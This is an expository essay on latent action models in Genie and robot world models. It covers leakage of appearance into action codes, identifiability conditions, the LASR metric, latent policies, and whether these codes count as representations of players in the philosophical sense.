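They then looked for such leakage in LAPA, the robot model with a discrete set of latent actions. They used recordings of robot arms and altered copies in which a different simulated robot made the same movement. They gave the encoder the current frame from the original and the next frame from the altered copy, then gave the decoder the same current frame and the resulting code. If the code had held only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the original robot one step later, but it drew something close to the other robot.

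They measured the result in decibels of PSNR, the image-matching score that Bruce and colleagues also used. The swapped version scored 7.3 dB lower than an ordinary reconstruction when compared with the original next frame, which means more than five times the squared error. When compared with the altered next frame, it scored only 1.9 dB lower than an ordinary reconstruction of the altered video, or about one and a half times the squared error. The output therefore matched the frame that the encoder had received much better than the frame that should have followed. The test changed only the robot's appearance and not the scenery, so it shows that appearance leaks into the code. The evidence for backgrounds is the proof and a linear simulation, in which the code held more of the background and less of the action when the background switched more often.

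Ayalew and colleagues looked for the same fault in video games, including three from the Procgen collection: Climber, Jumper and Ninja. Genie is not publicly available, so Schmidt and Jiang's model represented discrete codes. They collected groups of eight moments at which the recorded command was the same, took the code from one moment and applied it at another. If the prediction error is M in the code's original scene and M′ in the new scene, the leakage score is

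(M′ − M) / (M′ + M)

A code that works equally well everywhere scores 0, and a code that just copies the next frame scores close to 1. Schmidt and Jiang's model scored 0.68 on Climber, 0.50 on Jumper and 0.35 on Ninja. A score of 0.50 means the error was three times as large in a new scene. So the codes depended on their scenes even in simple games without added distractors, although part of the score may come from how the groups were formed. The same command can have different visible results, for example when a wall blocks the character, and a code that accurately recorded the movement would get a worse score for it.

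Genie's three-bit codes leave little room for copying, though they can carry a coarse hint, such as whether the next frame is brighter.

The linear analysis also reveals a related but subtler fault. Zhang and colleagues show that the code can contain any amount of the *current* frame without affecting the loss, because the decoder also has that frame and can subtract it. They prove that applying one random disturbance to both of the encoder's frames, and a different one to the decoder's, removes this freedom in their model.

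### When a code is guaranteed to match an action

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, asked under what conditions the best solution must be the right one. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if enough observable data would determine it. For Lachapelle, a good encoder should give each action one definite code in any given situation, use the same code for that action in every situation, and never give two different actions the same code.

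He proves that the requirements hold for every optimal solution if the data satisfy these conditions:

- The same action in the same situation always has the same result.
- Two different actions never have the same result in any situation.
- An action's result changes smoothly as the situation changes.
- The situations in which players take a given action form one connected region, with no gaps.
- For any two actions, there are situations in which players sometimes take one and sometimes the other.
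- There are at least as many codes as actions.

The connected region is the least obvious of these. It helps explain, as the previous section asked, why a code that means "left" in one scene shouldn't mean "jump" in another when the loss permits either. In Lachapelle's setup the encoder assigns each code a probability that varies smoothly with the frames, and a term in the loss drives these probabilities to 0 or 1. If two scenes are connected by a gradual series of situations in which players also press left, the code can't switch meaning along the way, because its probability would have to jump from 1 to 0 and a smooth function can't do that. If there is a gap in the series, the code can switch there.

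Platform games violate several of the conditions. Against a wall, pressing "right" has the same result as doing nothing. If an enemy moves at random, the same action can have different results. A controller with eight independent buttons has more combinations than Genie has codes. Genie's footage also came from hundreds of games with different artwork, so there is probably no continuous path of real frames from one game to another. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the codes could still be right, but nothing guarantees the consistency in Genie's examples. It has to come from how neural networks happen to generalise.

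The proof also does not cover vector quantisation, which Lachapelle conjectures could allow the sudden jumps that his smooth encoder rules out. It assumes that the player is somewhat unpredictable, because the code would have nothing to record if the player were fully predictable.

### Repairing a code and testing it

Robotics researchers have begun trying to measure and correct these faults. In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined DreamDojo, a robot simulator that learned from large amounts of human video through latent actions. When they replaced the robot's commands with zeros, the robot in the generated video kept moving. When they gave the simulator commands from a different video, the robot didn't reproduce the movements those commands had originally caused.

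They traced the problem to the codes and retrained the latent action model with three changes:

1. The loss gives more weight to the pixels of the body and the objects it handles than to the background. A separate image-segmentation model marks which pixels these are.
2. The codes for the same kind of manipulation move closer together, even across different scenes, and the codes for different kinds move apart.
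3. A frame paired with an exact copy of itself has to receive a fixed "nothing happened" code.

Wei and colleagues found that the typical response to a duplicated frame then fell from 0.527 to 0.043, where 0 is ideal. The codes' response to artificial camera shifts became 3.6 to 8.3 times smaller. In the original model, codes for different actions from the same recording were more similar than codes for the same action from different recordings, by a margin of 0.151, which means that the shared scene affected the codes more than the shared action did. This margin fell to 0.014.

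The corrections mark where the agent is and group its actions, which reconstruction doesn't do. They also make the latent action stand for a movement rather than a button press. Two identical frames count as "nothing happened" if the code stands for what the body did, but if it stands for a button press, the player could equally have been pressing a button to move into a wall.

Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, proposed a general test, the Latent Action Support Ratio or LASR. They define a code as functioning as an action to the extent that it adds information about the action beyond what two alternatives supply. One alternative is the robot's current state, which is often informative by itself, since a gripper that is already touching an object will probably close. The other is a control variable that has nothing to do with the action, such as how far the recording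 has progressed. For each alternative and for the code, they fit the same kind of simple predictor and measure its error on recordings it was not fitted to:

LASR = E_code / min(E_state, E_control)

The code's predictor and the control's both also receive the current state. A ratio below 1 means the code beats both alternatives. Zhou and colleagues apply the test to two targets, the recorded command and the change in the robot's physical state, which correspond to the command and movement readings. They report the geometric mean over the targets and several splits of the data as a typical score, along with the worst single score.

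Researchers tested five robot models on 2,048 transitions from 49 recorded demonstrations and on five simulated tasks. In the simulator, they tried four different actions from each starting state and counted how often a command decoded from the latent action code led to the right one of the four outcomes.

| Model | Typical score, recorded robot | Worst score, recorded robot | Typical score, simulator | Right outcome of four, simulator |
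|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLA | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.688 | 65.6% |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.860 | 48.6% |
| LAPA | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 50.4% |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 1.077 | 1.010 | 25.4% |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 1.157 | 0.988 | 26.8% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so LAPA's codes do contain some information about actions, although they carried the appearance of the wrong robot in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. They reduced the prediction error on the recorded robot by about 8%. UniVLA's codes were no better than the alternatives on this test.

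As a check, Zhou and colleagues also scored the recorded command itself. Its typical score was practically 0, but its worst was 0.174. A command predicts itself perfectly, so the remaining error must come from the other target, the physical change. A simple predictor could not fully predict the movement even from the true command.

A low LASR score is limited evidence because it depends on the chosen targets, predictors and controls. Zhou and colleagues state that it does not certify "causal action identity", meaning that the code corresponds to the action that caused the change. A code for something that merely accompanies the action could pass. A later section discusses whether passing such a test would make a code a *representation* of an action. The published scores cover only robots and include none for Genie.

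### How much Genie had to infer about its players

The argument's first premise, that Genie had to infer what the unseen players did, is too strong if it means which buttons they pressed. Nothing in training pushed the encoder to recover a press that changed nothing on the screen, or to separate two presses that had the same effect. If the premise means how players moved their characters, it holds where those movements were the largest unpredicted changes in the picture.

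Filtered videos of platform games come close to meeting that condition. The scenery mostly stands still, and many enemies follow fixed routes that a network can extrapolate from a few frames, but the player can turn or jump at any moment. The player's moves are also few enough to fit into eight codes, at least roughly.

The camera also helps. In many side-view games it follows the character, so a run to the right shifts nearly the whole picture to the left. In the linear analysis, this gives a small figure's movement a very large variance, so the code captures what the player does. A pan, which is a distractor when the camera moves on its own, becomes evidence of the player's action. Video from a head-mounted camera lacks this advantage. Lee and colleagues note that latent actions learned from such footage tend to encode the camera's motion and miss the physical changes the person makes.

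Zhang and colleagues recommend removing clips with strong exogenous changes, such as a shaking camera, from the training data when these changes vary more than the player's actions. The filter that Bruce and colleagues used to find clear gameplay for Genie did something similar, removing much of what could have competed with the player's actions for the eight codes. It also selected against streamers' faces, which would have competed with the jumps because no frame of the game predicts a nod or a laugh.

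No one has measured how well the codes follow the players' actions in the internet videos, because those videos have no record of button presses. The closest check is the CoinRun test, in which 200 labelled examples were enough to match codes to buttons. But that test used expert play in a single game, whereas the internet videos came from hundreds of games.

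## Where the player's habits are stored

Even a latent action that matched the player's input perfectly would record only one choice, such as a jump at one moment in one video. It couldn't contain the player's policy, because a policy also covers situations that aren't on the screen. The policy is π(a | o), the probability that the player takes action a when the screen shows o.

A system that represents players as agents, even in the thin sense of things that act by a policy, must therefore store something about their policies as well as their choices. This information could be in three places. The network that predicts frames may have learned the players' habits along with the rules of the game. Researchers can also train a separate network, called a latent policy, to predict the codes. Finally, a video generator that receives no actions has to predict what the people in a video will do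 next.

### Habits absorbed by the frame predictor

Suppose that players who reach a certain gap jump it 95% of the time and walk into it the other 5%. The encoder has access to the next frame, and its code has to convey which of the two happened. The smallest average amount of information that will do is the entropy of the choice:

H = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The figure would be 1 bit if players jumped half the time and 0 if they always jumped, since the decoder could then draw the jump from the scene alone.

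The 0.29 bits are enough only if the decoder already has the odds of jumping and walking. If it treated the two as equally likely, it would need a full bit every time. The shorter code therefore depends on the habit, "people jump here", being stored in the decoder.

Zhang and colleagues show the same thing in their linear model, where matrices replace the neural networks. They let the player's action depend on the current frame:

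a = Π_d o + π_s

The first term is the part of the action that the frame determines, and π_s is the random remainder. Solving for the best decoder gives a matrix with an extra term that reproduces the effect of the predictable part wherever the code does not carry it. The code then keeps the random remainder.

A one-dimensional example makes the result easier to follow. Let o be a character's distance from the middle of a platform, and suppose players tend to drift back towards the middle, so that a = −0.5o + s, with s random. The game just adds the action to the position, o′ = o + a, which gives

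o′ = 0.5o + s

Two different solutions predict this perfectly. In one, the code carries the whole action a, and the decoder computes o + a, which is the true rule of the game. In the other, the code carries only s, and the decoder computes 0.5o + s. The factor 0.5 combines the game's rule (1) with the players' habit (−0.5), and these two parts can't be recovered from 0.5 alone. A code of zero means "stand still" in the first solution and "do what players usually do here" in the second.

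The reconstruction loss doesn't favour either solution, so a code with spare capacity may still store the predictable part of the action. Genie's codes may well have spare capacity at the gap. Each can carry up to three bits, and the loss doesn't penalise using them, so "jump" and "walk on" could have separate codes however predictable the players are. The code must carry at least 0.29 bits, but Genie's codes may carry more.

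In simulations, Zhang and colleagues mixed a fixed rule with random behaviour in varying proportions. The more the rule dominated, the less information the code contained about the action. They recommend training on play with more randomness and warn that recordings of experts may not be enough. This is a concern for Genie, because Bruce and colleagues used "speedrun" as one of their words for finding videos, and speedrunners rehearse a route until they can repeat it.

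The dynamics model, which generates the frames during play, has the same task as the decoder. When the codes omit something that can be predicted from the scene, the dynamics model has to fill it in. A habit learned this way would appear during play as something the user didn't ask for.

The frames alone also can't show where habit ends and the rules of the game begin. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses the example of a video of a television screen whose channel changes over time. The picture could be the same whether somebody is pressing a remote control or the set is changing channels by itself. In general, a video shows only a mixture:

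p(o′ | o) = Σₐ π(a | o) · p(o′ | o, a)

The probability of each next frame given the current one is a sum over the player's possible actions. Each term multiplies the probability that the player takes an action by the probability that the game responds to it with that frame. Many combinations of player and game give the same total. If the footage shows a jump at 95% of visits to a gap, the player could be choosing to jump 95% of the time. The player could also be pressing jump every time while the game fails to register one press in twenty, or a hidden spring could be launching 95% of characters without any button press.

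The paper proves that recordings of several players can determine both the players' policies and the game's dynamics, apart from the arbitrary names of the actions. The players must behave differently enough, the game must respond to all of them in the same way, and it must be known who made which recording. If one player goes up at the gap 95% of the time and another only 40%, the spring can't be the whole explanation, because it would launch both equally often. Genie's footage came from many players, but its networks received only the frames, with no record of who was playing, so the proof doesn't cover it.

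A frame predictor that has absorbed a habit has therefore learned what tends to follow a gap. Its training doesn't mark whether a person or the game produced this regularity. A habit stored in this form is weak evidence that the network represents a player, even in the thin sense.

Project Genie, the web application for Genie 3, may reproduce a habit learned from players. Harper's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* describes an imitation of *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* in which Link, the hero, automatically opens a paraglider when he jumps off a cliff. In the original game, the player must press a button to open it. Players who jump off cliffs usually open the paraglider, because a long fall is dangerous. A model trained on recordings of their play could have learned that a paraglider follows a jump.

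The paraglider could have opened for other reasons. Project Genie's controls are limited to the W, A, S and D keys, the arrow keys and the space bar. If the controls used in training didn't include an equivalent of the original button, the model had to predict the paraglider from the picture, however unpredictable the players were. Harper doesn't report which keys were in use, so a second press of the space bar might have opened it. The prompt might have mentioned a paraglider, or the training data might have included games in which one opens by itself. Repeating the same leap many times with different keys, and with none, would rule out some of these explanations. Even then, we would learn little about latent actions, because DeepMind has not disclosed whether Genie 3 learned from them.

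### A separate network for the policy

A latent policy stores habits explicitly. To make one, researchers use the trained encoder to label every moment in a set of videos with a code, then train a second network to predict that code from only the current and earlier frames. The encoder labels a change after it has happened, but the latent policy must predict the player's choice beforehand. The latent policy directly estimates π(a | o), with codes in place of button presses.

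In their CoinRun test, Bruce and colleagues imitated an expert player, a program that had learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They froze the latent action model trained on internet videos, used it to label the expert's videos with codes, and trained a new network, the latent policy, on those labels. To translate codes into buttons, they took a small set of expert moments with recorded buttons and listed the buttons that had accompanied each code. During play, the latent policy picks a code and the system draws a button from that code's list.

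The latent policy was compared with a player that pressed buttons at random and one that had learned to imitate the expert from its true button presses. Each player's score was the percentage of levels it solved in 100 attempts, averaged over five training runs, in an easy and a hard version of the game. With as few as 200 labelled samples, the latent policy matched the imitator. The imitator was meant as an upper limit for this kind of copying, so matching it was the best result the test allowed, but it doesn't show that the latent policy played as well as the expert.

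Because the lists ignore the screen, everything this player has learned about when to jump is in the latent policy, which was trained on video. But those videos showed one program playing CoinRun, a game almost certainly absent from Genie's training data, so the policy learned that program's habits. Bruce and colleagues trained the policy after the simulator and separately from it, and a user who plays Genie never runs the policy.

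Schmidt and Jiang ran a larger test on the 16 Procgen games, with a separate model for each. They trained on about 8 million frames per game from an expert program, with its actions hidden. They then used two methods to make the latent policy play the real game.

In the first test, the policy practised in the game, received rewards, and adjusted its last layers. Within 4 million frames it recovered the expert's full performance, and in 9 of the 16 games it did better than the expert. A program that learned from scratch with PPO, a standard method, reached 44% of the expert's performance in the same number of frames. In the second test, the policy did not practise and learned from a small set of moments with recorded actions. Fewer than 256 of these moments were enough to match the PPO program after 4 million frames. Adding more improved the result, but it levelled off below what practice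 achieved, probably because a code can correspond to different actions in different situations.

The 44% figure shows how much the video helped. The expert-level result also depended on rewards, so it overstates how much of the expert's policy the latent policy had copied. Schmidt and Jiang add that when an action has a delayed effect, the latent policy assigns the action to the moment its effect becomes visible. They also note that web videos mix players with different skill levels and goals. A latent policy trained on such videos without information about who is playing would predict what players in general do, which may not be what any one of them would do.

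Schmidt and Jiang trained their policy to minimise the squared difference between its output and the encoder's code, which can make the policy average distinct choices. If half the players pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average is straight into the obstacle. *LAFP* (Lyu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) instead used flow matching, which trains the network to turn random numbers, step by step, into one of the plausible codes. Different random numbers lead to different choices, so the network can reproduce the variety in the recordings.

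Lyu and colleagues compared a flow-based policy with an averaging policy on the 16 Procgen games, training one model per game with action labels for about 10% of the data. On average, the flow-based policy reached the game's maximum score in 62.6% of attempts, against 53.9% for the averaging policy. Success rose from 31.8% to 87.0% in Miner but only from 94.0% to 96.4% in CoinRun, so CoinRun may have been an easy game on which to test Genie. The flow-based policy's codes also matched the spread of the encoder's codes more closely in all 16 games. A network can thus copy a player's most typical behaviour and still lose the alternatives, which are also part of the policy.

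The latent policy can differ from the policy of the people in the videos. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), Ki, Chen and colleagues tried to improve on recorded behaviour that included failed attempts. They trained a second network to score how likely each recorded latent action was to lead to a given goal, then trained a flow-based policy on the actions that scored well for that goal. On a simulated task with a robot arm and one cube, with action labels for 5% of the recordings, this policy succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the best rival method and 4% for a flow-based policy that simply imitated the recordings. With labels for 1% of the recordings, their policy succeeded 50% of the time, and no rival exceeded 2%. In simulated mazes, another method did considerably better.

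Ki and colleagues also confirmed that the codes represent outcomes. For 95% of the outcomes they sampled, they found at least two substantially different sequences of commands that led to the same outcome, and such sequences share a code. The latent policy in their system therefore chooses where the arm should end up, and a separate decoder finds commands to get it there. The same encoder and recordings can yield a policy that copies the recorded behaviour or one that is better than any followed in the recordings, so the codes don't determine which policy a system will have.

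### Video generators that receive no actions

The networks in video generators such as Sora 2 have a different task from Genie's dynamics model. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes the usual design, which has two networks that receive no actions. One learns to compress video, and the other learns to turn random noise into a compressed clip that fits a text prompt.

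Suppose the prompt asks for footage of a platform game and the clip shows a character running towards a gap. The prompt doesn't specify whether the character jumps. The random noise can determine this for one clip, but to produce realistic clips the network must have learned how often people jump. The generator therefore has to learn the left side of the mixture formula, p(o′ | o), which depends on both the player's policy and the rules of the game.

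Robotics researchers have used this fact to build robot controllers from video generators. In *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025), the generator takes a picture of a scene and a written task, and produces video of a robot carrying out the task. A second network predicts the robot's actions from the generator's hidden layers, which are its internal calculations, rather than from the finished frames. Both networks were trained on robot demonstrations. *mimic-video* (2025) argues that such hidden layers contain "visual action plans", so a small network only has to translate a plan into arm movements. In its case study, features from a high-quality video model were enough to recover the movements after training on very little action data.

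*TAPESTRY* (Collins, Lee and Wachakorn, 2026) trains a video generator on robot demonstrations, treating each action as if it were a small patch of video. When the robot is working, the network generates only the action patches and no video, which takes 84 milliseconds for each short sequence of movements. The same layers that learned to predict video now produce the actions.

These results are consistent with a video generator storing policies, but each system also trained on recorded robot actions. The policy could have come from that extra training, with the generator contributing only a good description of the scene. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) helps separate these explanations. Its action network reads features from a video generator, and the researchers varied the starting weights of each network separately. When the generator had first trained on predicting video from the robot's own setting,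 success on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot tasks, was 19.67 percentage points higher than with direct training. The action network in that comparison started from the original generator's weights, so most of the gain came from the generator's training on video prediction.

This gives the generator some of the credit, but it doesn't show what the generator learned, because video of the robot's setting shows both how the objects look and move and what the robot tends to do next. All of this evidence also concerns robots, where a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" already gives the goal. With gameplay video, a generator would have to infer the player's goal from the picture.

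### What a supplied action saves the simulator

A playable simulator has an easier task because somebody supplies the action. It needs to learn only the game's response, p(o′ | o, a), which is the last factor in the mixture formula.

Video models that predict tokens, including Genie's dynamics model, are trained with a loss that in effect measures, in bits, how unlikely the model's predictions made the correct next frame. Without actions as input, a model that has learned the 95% habit has an average loss of 0.29 bits per visit to the gap. A model that has learned nothing about players and gives each outcome an even chance has a loss of 1 bit, so training pushes it to learn the habit and remove the extra 0.71 bits. If the model is also given a code for whether the character jumped, the choice adds nothing to the loss even if the model hasn't learned the habit, so training no longer pushes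 the model to learn it.

No one could recover the players' habits from a model that had learned only how the game responds. You couldn't tell from a perfect chess simulator which openings its users prefer, because the rules allow every style of play. A playable simulator therefore needs less of a player model than a passive video generator trained on the same footage. If representing players were evidence of something like agency, a passive generator such as Sora 2 would be a more promising place to look for it than a playable simulator such as Genie.

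Latent action codes don't fully spare the dynamics model from predicting the player's choices. A code may leave out part of a choice. Genie's eight codes, for example, can't cover all the combinations on a controller, so the dynamics model has to use the scene to predict whatever they omit, including the player's habits. The codes also don't specify what characters that nobody controls will do.

A less obvious reason is that a player's choice can be evidence about the scene. Someone who knows a level by heart may jump before the gap has scrolled into view, so a jump on open ground makes a gap just off the screen more likely. A simulator that has learned this habit can predict the next frame better, even though it is given the player's choice. During play, gaps would then tend to appear because the user jumped. This would be a sign that the simulator had stored something about players, and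 researchers could test for it by comparing the scenery that follows random jumps with the scenery that follows random steps.

The remaining reason is that some simulators begin as passive generators. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes one built from Wan2.2, a video generator. According to the paper, such generators have learned much about how scenes look and behave, but not how controls change what is on the screen. The developers added keyboard input and retrained all the network's parameters on video with recorded actions. The original generator had to predict what people in its videos would do. Retraining with actions supplied removes the need for that knowledge but may not erase it. A simulator made this way could therefore contain more of a player model than one trained with actions from the start, as Genie's dynamics model was.

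## When a latent action counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers call almost any internal state of a network a "representation", so Genie's codes qualify in that loose sense. The claim that Genie represents an agent needs the stricter sense that psychologists use to explain behaviour. In an example from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions, moving differently each time. We can explain every case by saying that the squirrel represents where the feeder is and has the goal of reaching it.

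Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this stricter sense into tests that researchers can run on a neural network. An internal state represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

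Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a definition of representation. She gives the example of a language model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could check whether the model's internal numbers contain information about parts of speech, whether removing that information makes the model's judgements worse, and whether changing the encoding of "waltzes" from verb to noun makes the model accept the sentence.

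The criteria draw on two philosophical accounts. For Shea, representations are internal states whose relations to the world help a system perform a task, and such systems arise because natural selection or learning stabilises what works. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines a thing's function as what things of its kind have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. The eyeblink reflex's function is to keep foreign matter out of the eye, even if most blinks keep nothing out. A representation is wrong when it fails at such a function. For Genie's codes, training takes the place of natural selection, because it kept the encoder settings that improved prediction of the next frame.

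### Do the codes carry information about the player?

Harding measures information by how much a state reduces uncertainty about a property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state h. Researchers usually can't calculate H(Z | h) directly, but they can train a probe to predict Z from h. The probe's average loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information h carries about Z.

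Suppose a player chooses left, right, jump and nothing equally often, so that the entropy of the choice, H(Z), is 2 bits. If a probe that receives only the latent action predicts the choice with an average loss of 0.5 bits on new clips, the latent action carries at least 1.5 bits about the choice. The CoinRun table that translated codes into buttons was a crude probe of this kind, and it worked well enough to play the game. Genie's internet videos have no record of button presses, so nobody can train a probe for them on those videos.

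Passing this test proves little, because a code for "left" also carries information about the scrolling background, the player's thumb and anything else that tends to accompany a step to the left. Carrying information is also symmetrical. A button press carries as much information about the code as the code does about the press, yet nobody would say that the press represents the code. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar point about a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody relies on that information to navigate.

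### Does the system use that information?

To test for use, Harding proposes removing information about one property from a state without changing the rest, then checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the state contains the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" might also make the prediction worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had used the subject's number.

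Bruce and colleagues' comparison of inferred and random codes resembles the first half of this test, and it shows that the dynamics model uses the codes. But replacing a code with a random one removes all the information the original carried, including any about the camera or other characters, so the comparison can't show that the model relies on the codes' information about the character's movement in particular.

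Moving a code from one video to another is more informative, because a researcher can see whether the expected movement transfers too. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAPT-Scale*, did this with a latent action model trained on 23,300 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. They gave the decoder the picture from a "target" video and the latent action from a "donor" video. For comparison, they also generated each video with its own latent action. In all three pairs they show, the donor's latent action redirected short-term movement in the target video, mainly of hands and objects, while the layout of the target scene stayed largely the same.

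We would expect this result if the latent action represented movement. In Lee and colleagues' swap test, by contrast, transferring the code also transferred the robot's appearance. But the evidence for this result is three illustrated examples with no score, and Xiang and colleagues describe the movement as relative to the camera. In first-person video, turning the wearer's head can shift the hands on the screen as much as moving the hands can.

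Their model also differs from Genie in having continuous latent actions and a loss that rewards matching the recorded optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. When Xiang and colleagues trained a version with vector quantisation, which Genie uses, a linear probe recognised the human action from its codes 23.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for their full model. Donor replacement may therefore not work as well in Genie as it did in LAPT-Scale.

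Genie's users run a simpler version of the experiment whenever they use the code for "left", which acquired its meaning in other scenes, to direct movement in a new picture. The codes have consistent effects in Genie's printed examples, which is some evidence, though from selected cases, that the dynamics model uses them for information about movement.

### Can a code be wrong about the player?

Information alone can't account for error. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, carrying information is factive, which means that a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024)).

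 A theory of representation therefore has to add some standard by which a state can be wrong.

By Harding's standard, a state misrepresents a property if correcting the state improves the output in the expected way. To apply this to a code, imagine a character on a line and a simple decoder that adds the coded move to the character's position. "Right" adds 1, "left" subtracts 1 and "still" adds 0. The table gives the squared error of the predicted position, first with the encoder's code and then with a code "corrected" to match what the player pressed.

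| What happened | Encoder's code | Error | Code matching the press | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gust moves the character right; the player presses nothing | Right | 0 | Still | 1 |
| The player presses right against a wall | Still | 0 | Right | 1 |
| The player presses left and the character moves left, but unfamiliar artwork misleads the encoder | Right | 4 | Left | 0 |

In the last case the correction helps, so the code was wrong. But the press and the movement agree there, so we can't tell from this case which of them the code was wrong about. At the wall, where they disagree, correcting the code to match the press makes the prediction worse. A better decoder might predict no movement at the wall with either code, and then the correction would make no difference. A loss that rewards only frame prediction therefore gives a standard for whether a code is correct about changes on the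 screen, but not about the player.

Millikan's account leads to the same conclusion. For her, a description is true if the world is as its user needs it to be to succeed in the normal way. My belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help keep me dry in the normal way only if the umbrella is there. Likewise, the decoder can draw the right frame from the code for "left" only if the character moved left, but nobody has to have pressed anything.

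A defender could reply that players caused nearly all these movements, so the codes were useful only because people pressed buttons. But the cause of a condition needn't be part of what a sign represents. Millikan discusses a hen's call that brings her chicks to food. The hen may usually find food by scratching the ground, but the call is about the food, because the call benefits the chicks only if there is food.

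Yetman rejects the error criterion because accuracy doesn't guarantee success, and success doesn't require full accuracy. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other road. Yetman therefore requires only that a state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour. This makes it easier for a code to count as representing a movement, but not the player, because the decoder's output depends on the movement whether or not a player's thumb caused it.

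The answer changes with the task, because Harding's criteria apply relative to a task. In the CoinRun test, the task was to press the buttons an expert would press, so a code that led to the wrong button would be wrong about the expert's action. Yetman objects to tying representation to single tasks, because having a map of Toronto should help explain any journey across the city. Another difficulty is that Genie's codes acquired their meanings before anyone matched them to buttons, so the standard of correctness belongs to the larger system that Bruce and colleagues built for the test. VPT's labelling model, by contrast, trained on recorded button presses, so its training did supply a standard of correctness about players.

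Latent actions that are almost equally good for predicting frames can differ considerably in how well they serve as labels for actions. When Xiang and colleagues removed the optical-flow term from their loss, their model's reconstructions were almost as good as before, with a PSNR of 34.30 dB instead of 34.42. But the robot policy that learned from its latent actions succeeded on 77.8% of attempts at a set of simulated tasks, compared with 89.3% for the full model.

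### From description to instruction

In training, Genie's encoder infers one of eight codes after the change has happened, and the code is wrong if it doesn't fit the change. In play, the user chooses a code first, and the new frame is wrong if it doesn't fit the code. Millikan illustrates this difference with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If the list is an inventory of what somebody has bought and it doesn't match the bag, the list is wrong. If it is a shopping list, the contents of the bag are wrong. Millikan calls the inventory *descriptive* and the shopping list *directive*, and in these terms Genie's codes are descriptive in training and directive in play.

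A state that becomes directive can still be a representation. Ward (2026) argues that philosophers have focused on states that represent what the world is like, although neuroscientists also attribute content to motor commands.

Some signs both describe and direct. A hen's food call describes where there is food and directs her chicks to come and eat. It prompts them to act without first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat. Millikan calls such signs pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal that faces both ways.

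While the dynamics model is being trained, a latent action describes the recorded change, because the encoder inferred it from the real next frame. It also directs the dynamics model to generate a frame that fits. But the stop-gradient lets only the small decoder's errors correct the latent action, so for the dynamics model it is a fixed instruction from the start.

During play, there is no recorded change for the user's code to describe. The code could still describe what is about to happen, as Millikan thinks human intentions do. My intention to go to the shop directs me there and also describes what I will do, so I can plan around it. But the intention behind the code belongs to the user, and the simulator receives only the code.

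Millikan also mentions cells in a monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey is about to grasp food and when it sees another monkey do so. She speculates that infants imitate others through similar states, which picture another's act and direct their own. Genie's codes resemble these states because they stand for other people's moves in training and direct moves in play. The resemblance is incomplete because the user, not Genie, chooses the moves in play.

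### What survives without the encoder

The playable system keeps eight vectors and a dynamics model that responds to them. The vectors contain no record of what any player did in any video. That information was in the sequence of codes the encoder assigned to each video, and during play the user supplies a new sequence.

The system arguably still represents actions, because its codes work in pictures unlike any in the training data. Yetman contrasts representation with a look-up table, which can return only stored answers. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. Genie moves characters in sketches and photographs that it never trained on, so it can't simply be retrieving stored frames. A better explanation is that it has learned something general, such as "the character moves left", and applies it to each picture. It can also apply it wrongly. If the code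 that normally moves a character left makes it jump, the simulator has failed at what it learned to do. Yetman cautions, though, that success on unfamiliar inputs suggests representation but doesn't prove it.

The opposing argument is that a user's code could be just an input that changes the output in a regular way, like a car's steering wheel. The wheel also has consistent effects on roads the car has never been on. Its angle carries information about the car's path, helps to cause that path and produces the wrong result if the linkage breaks. The mechanics explain all of this without the claim that the wheel represents a turn.

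The comparison to a steering wheel fits the eight vectors better than it fits the dynamics model. A steering wheel acts through a fixed linkage, while the same code has to change different pixels in each picture, because the character may be anywhere on the screen and drawn in any style. The dynamics model has to combine the code with the picture to determine what a step to the left looks like there. So if the playable system represents an action, the best candidate for the representation is a state inside the dynamics model that depends on both. It would most likely represent a movement of the character, since the codes got their meanings from changes on the screen.

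Harding's tests could settle some of this. A researcher could train probes on the dynamics model's hidden layers to detect the character's movement and the camera's, then remove only the information about the character's movement. If the character stopped while the scenery kept scrolling, the dynamics model would be using a representation of the character's movement. Outside researchers can't run this test on Genie, because Bruce and colleagues chose not to release the trained model.

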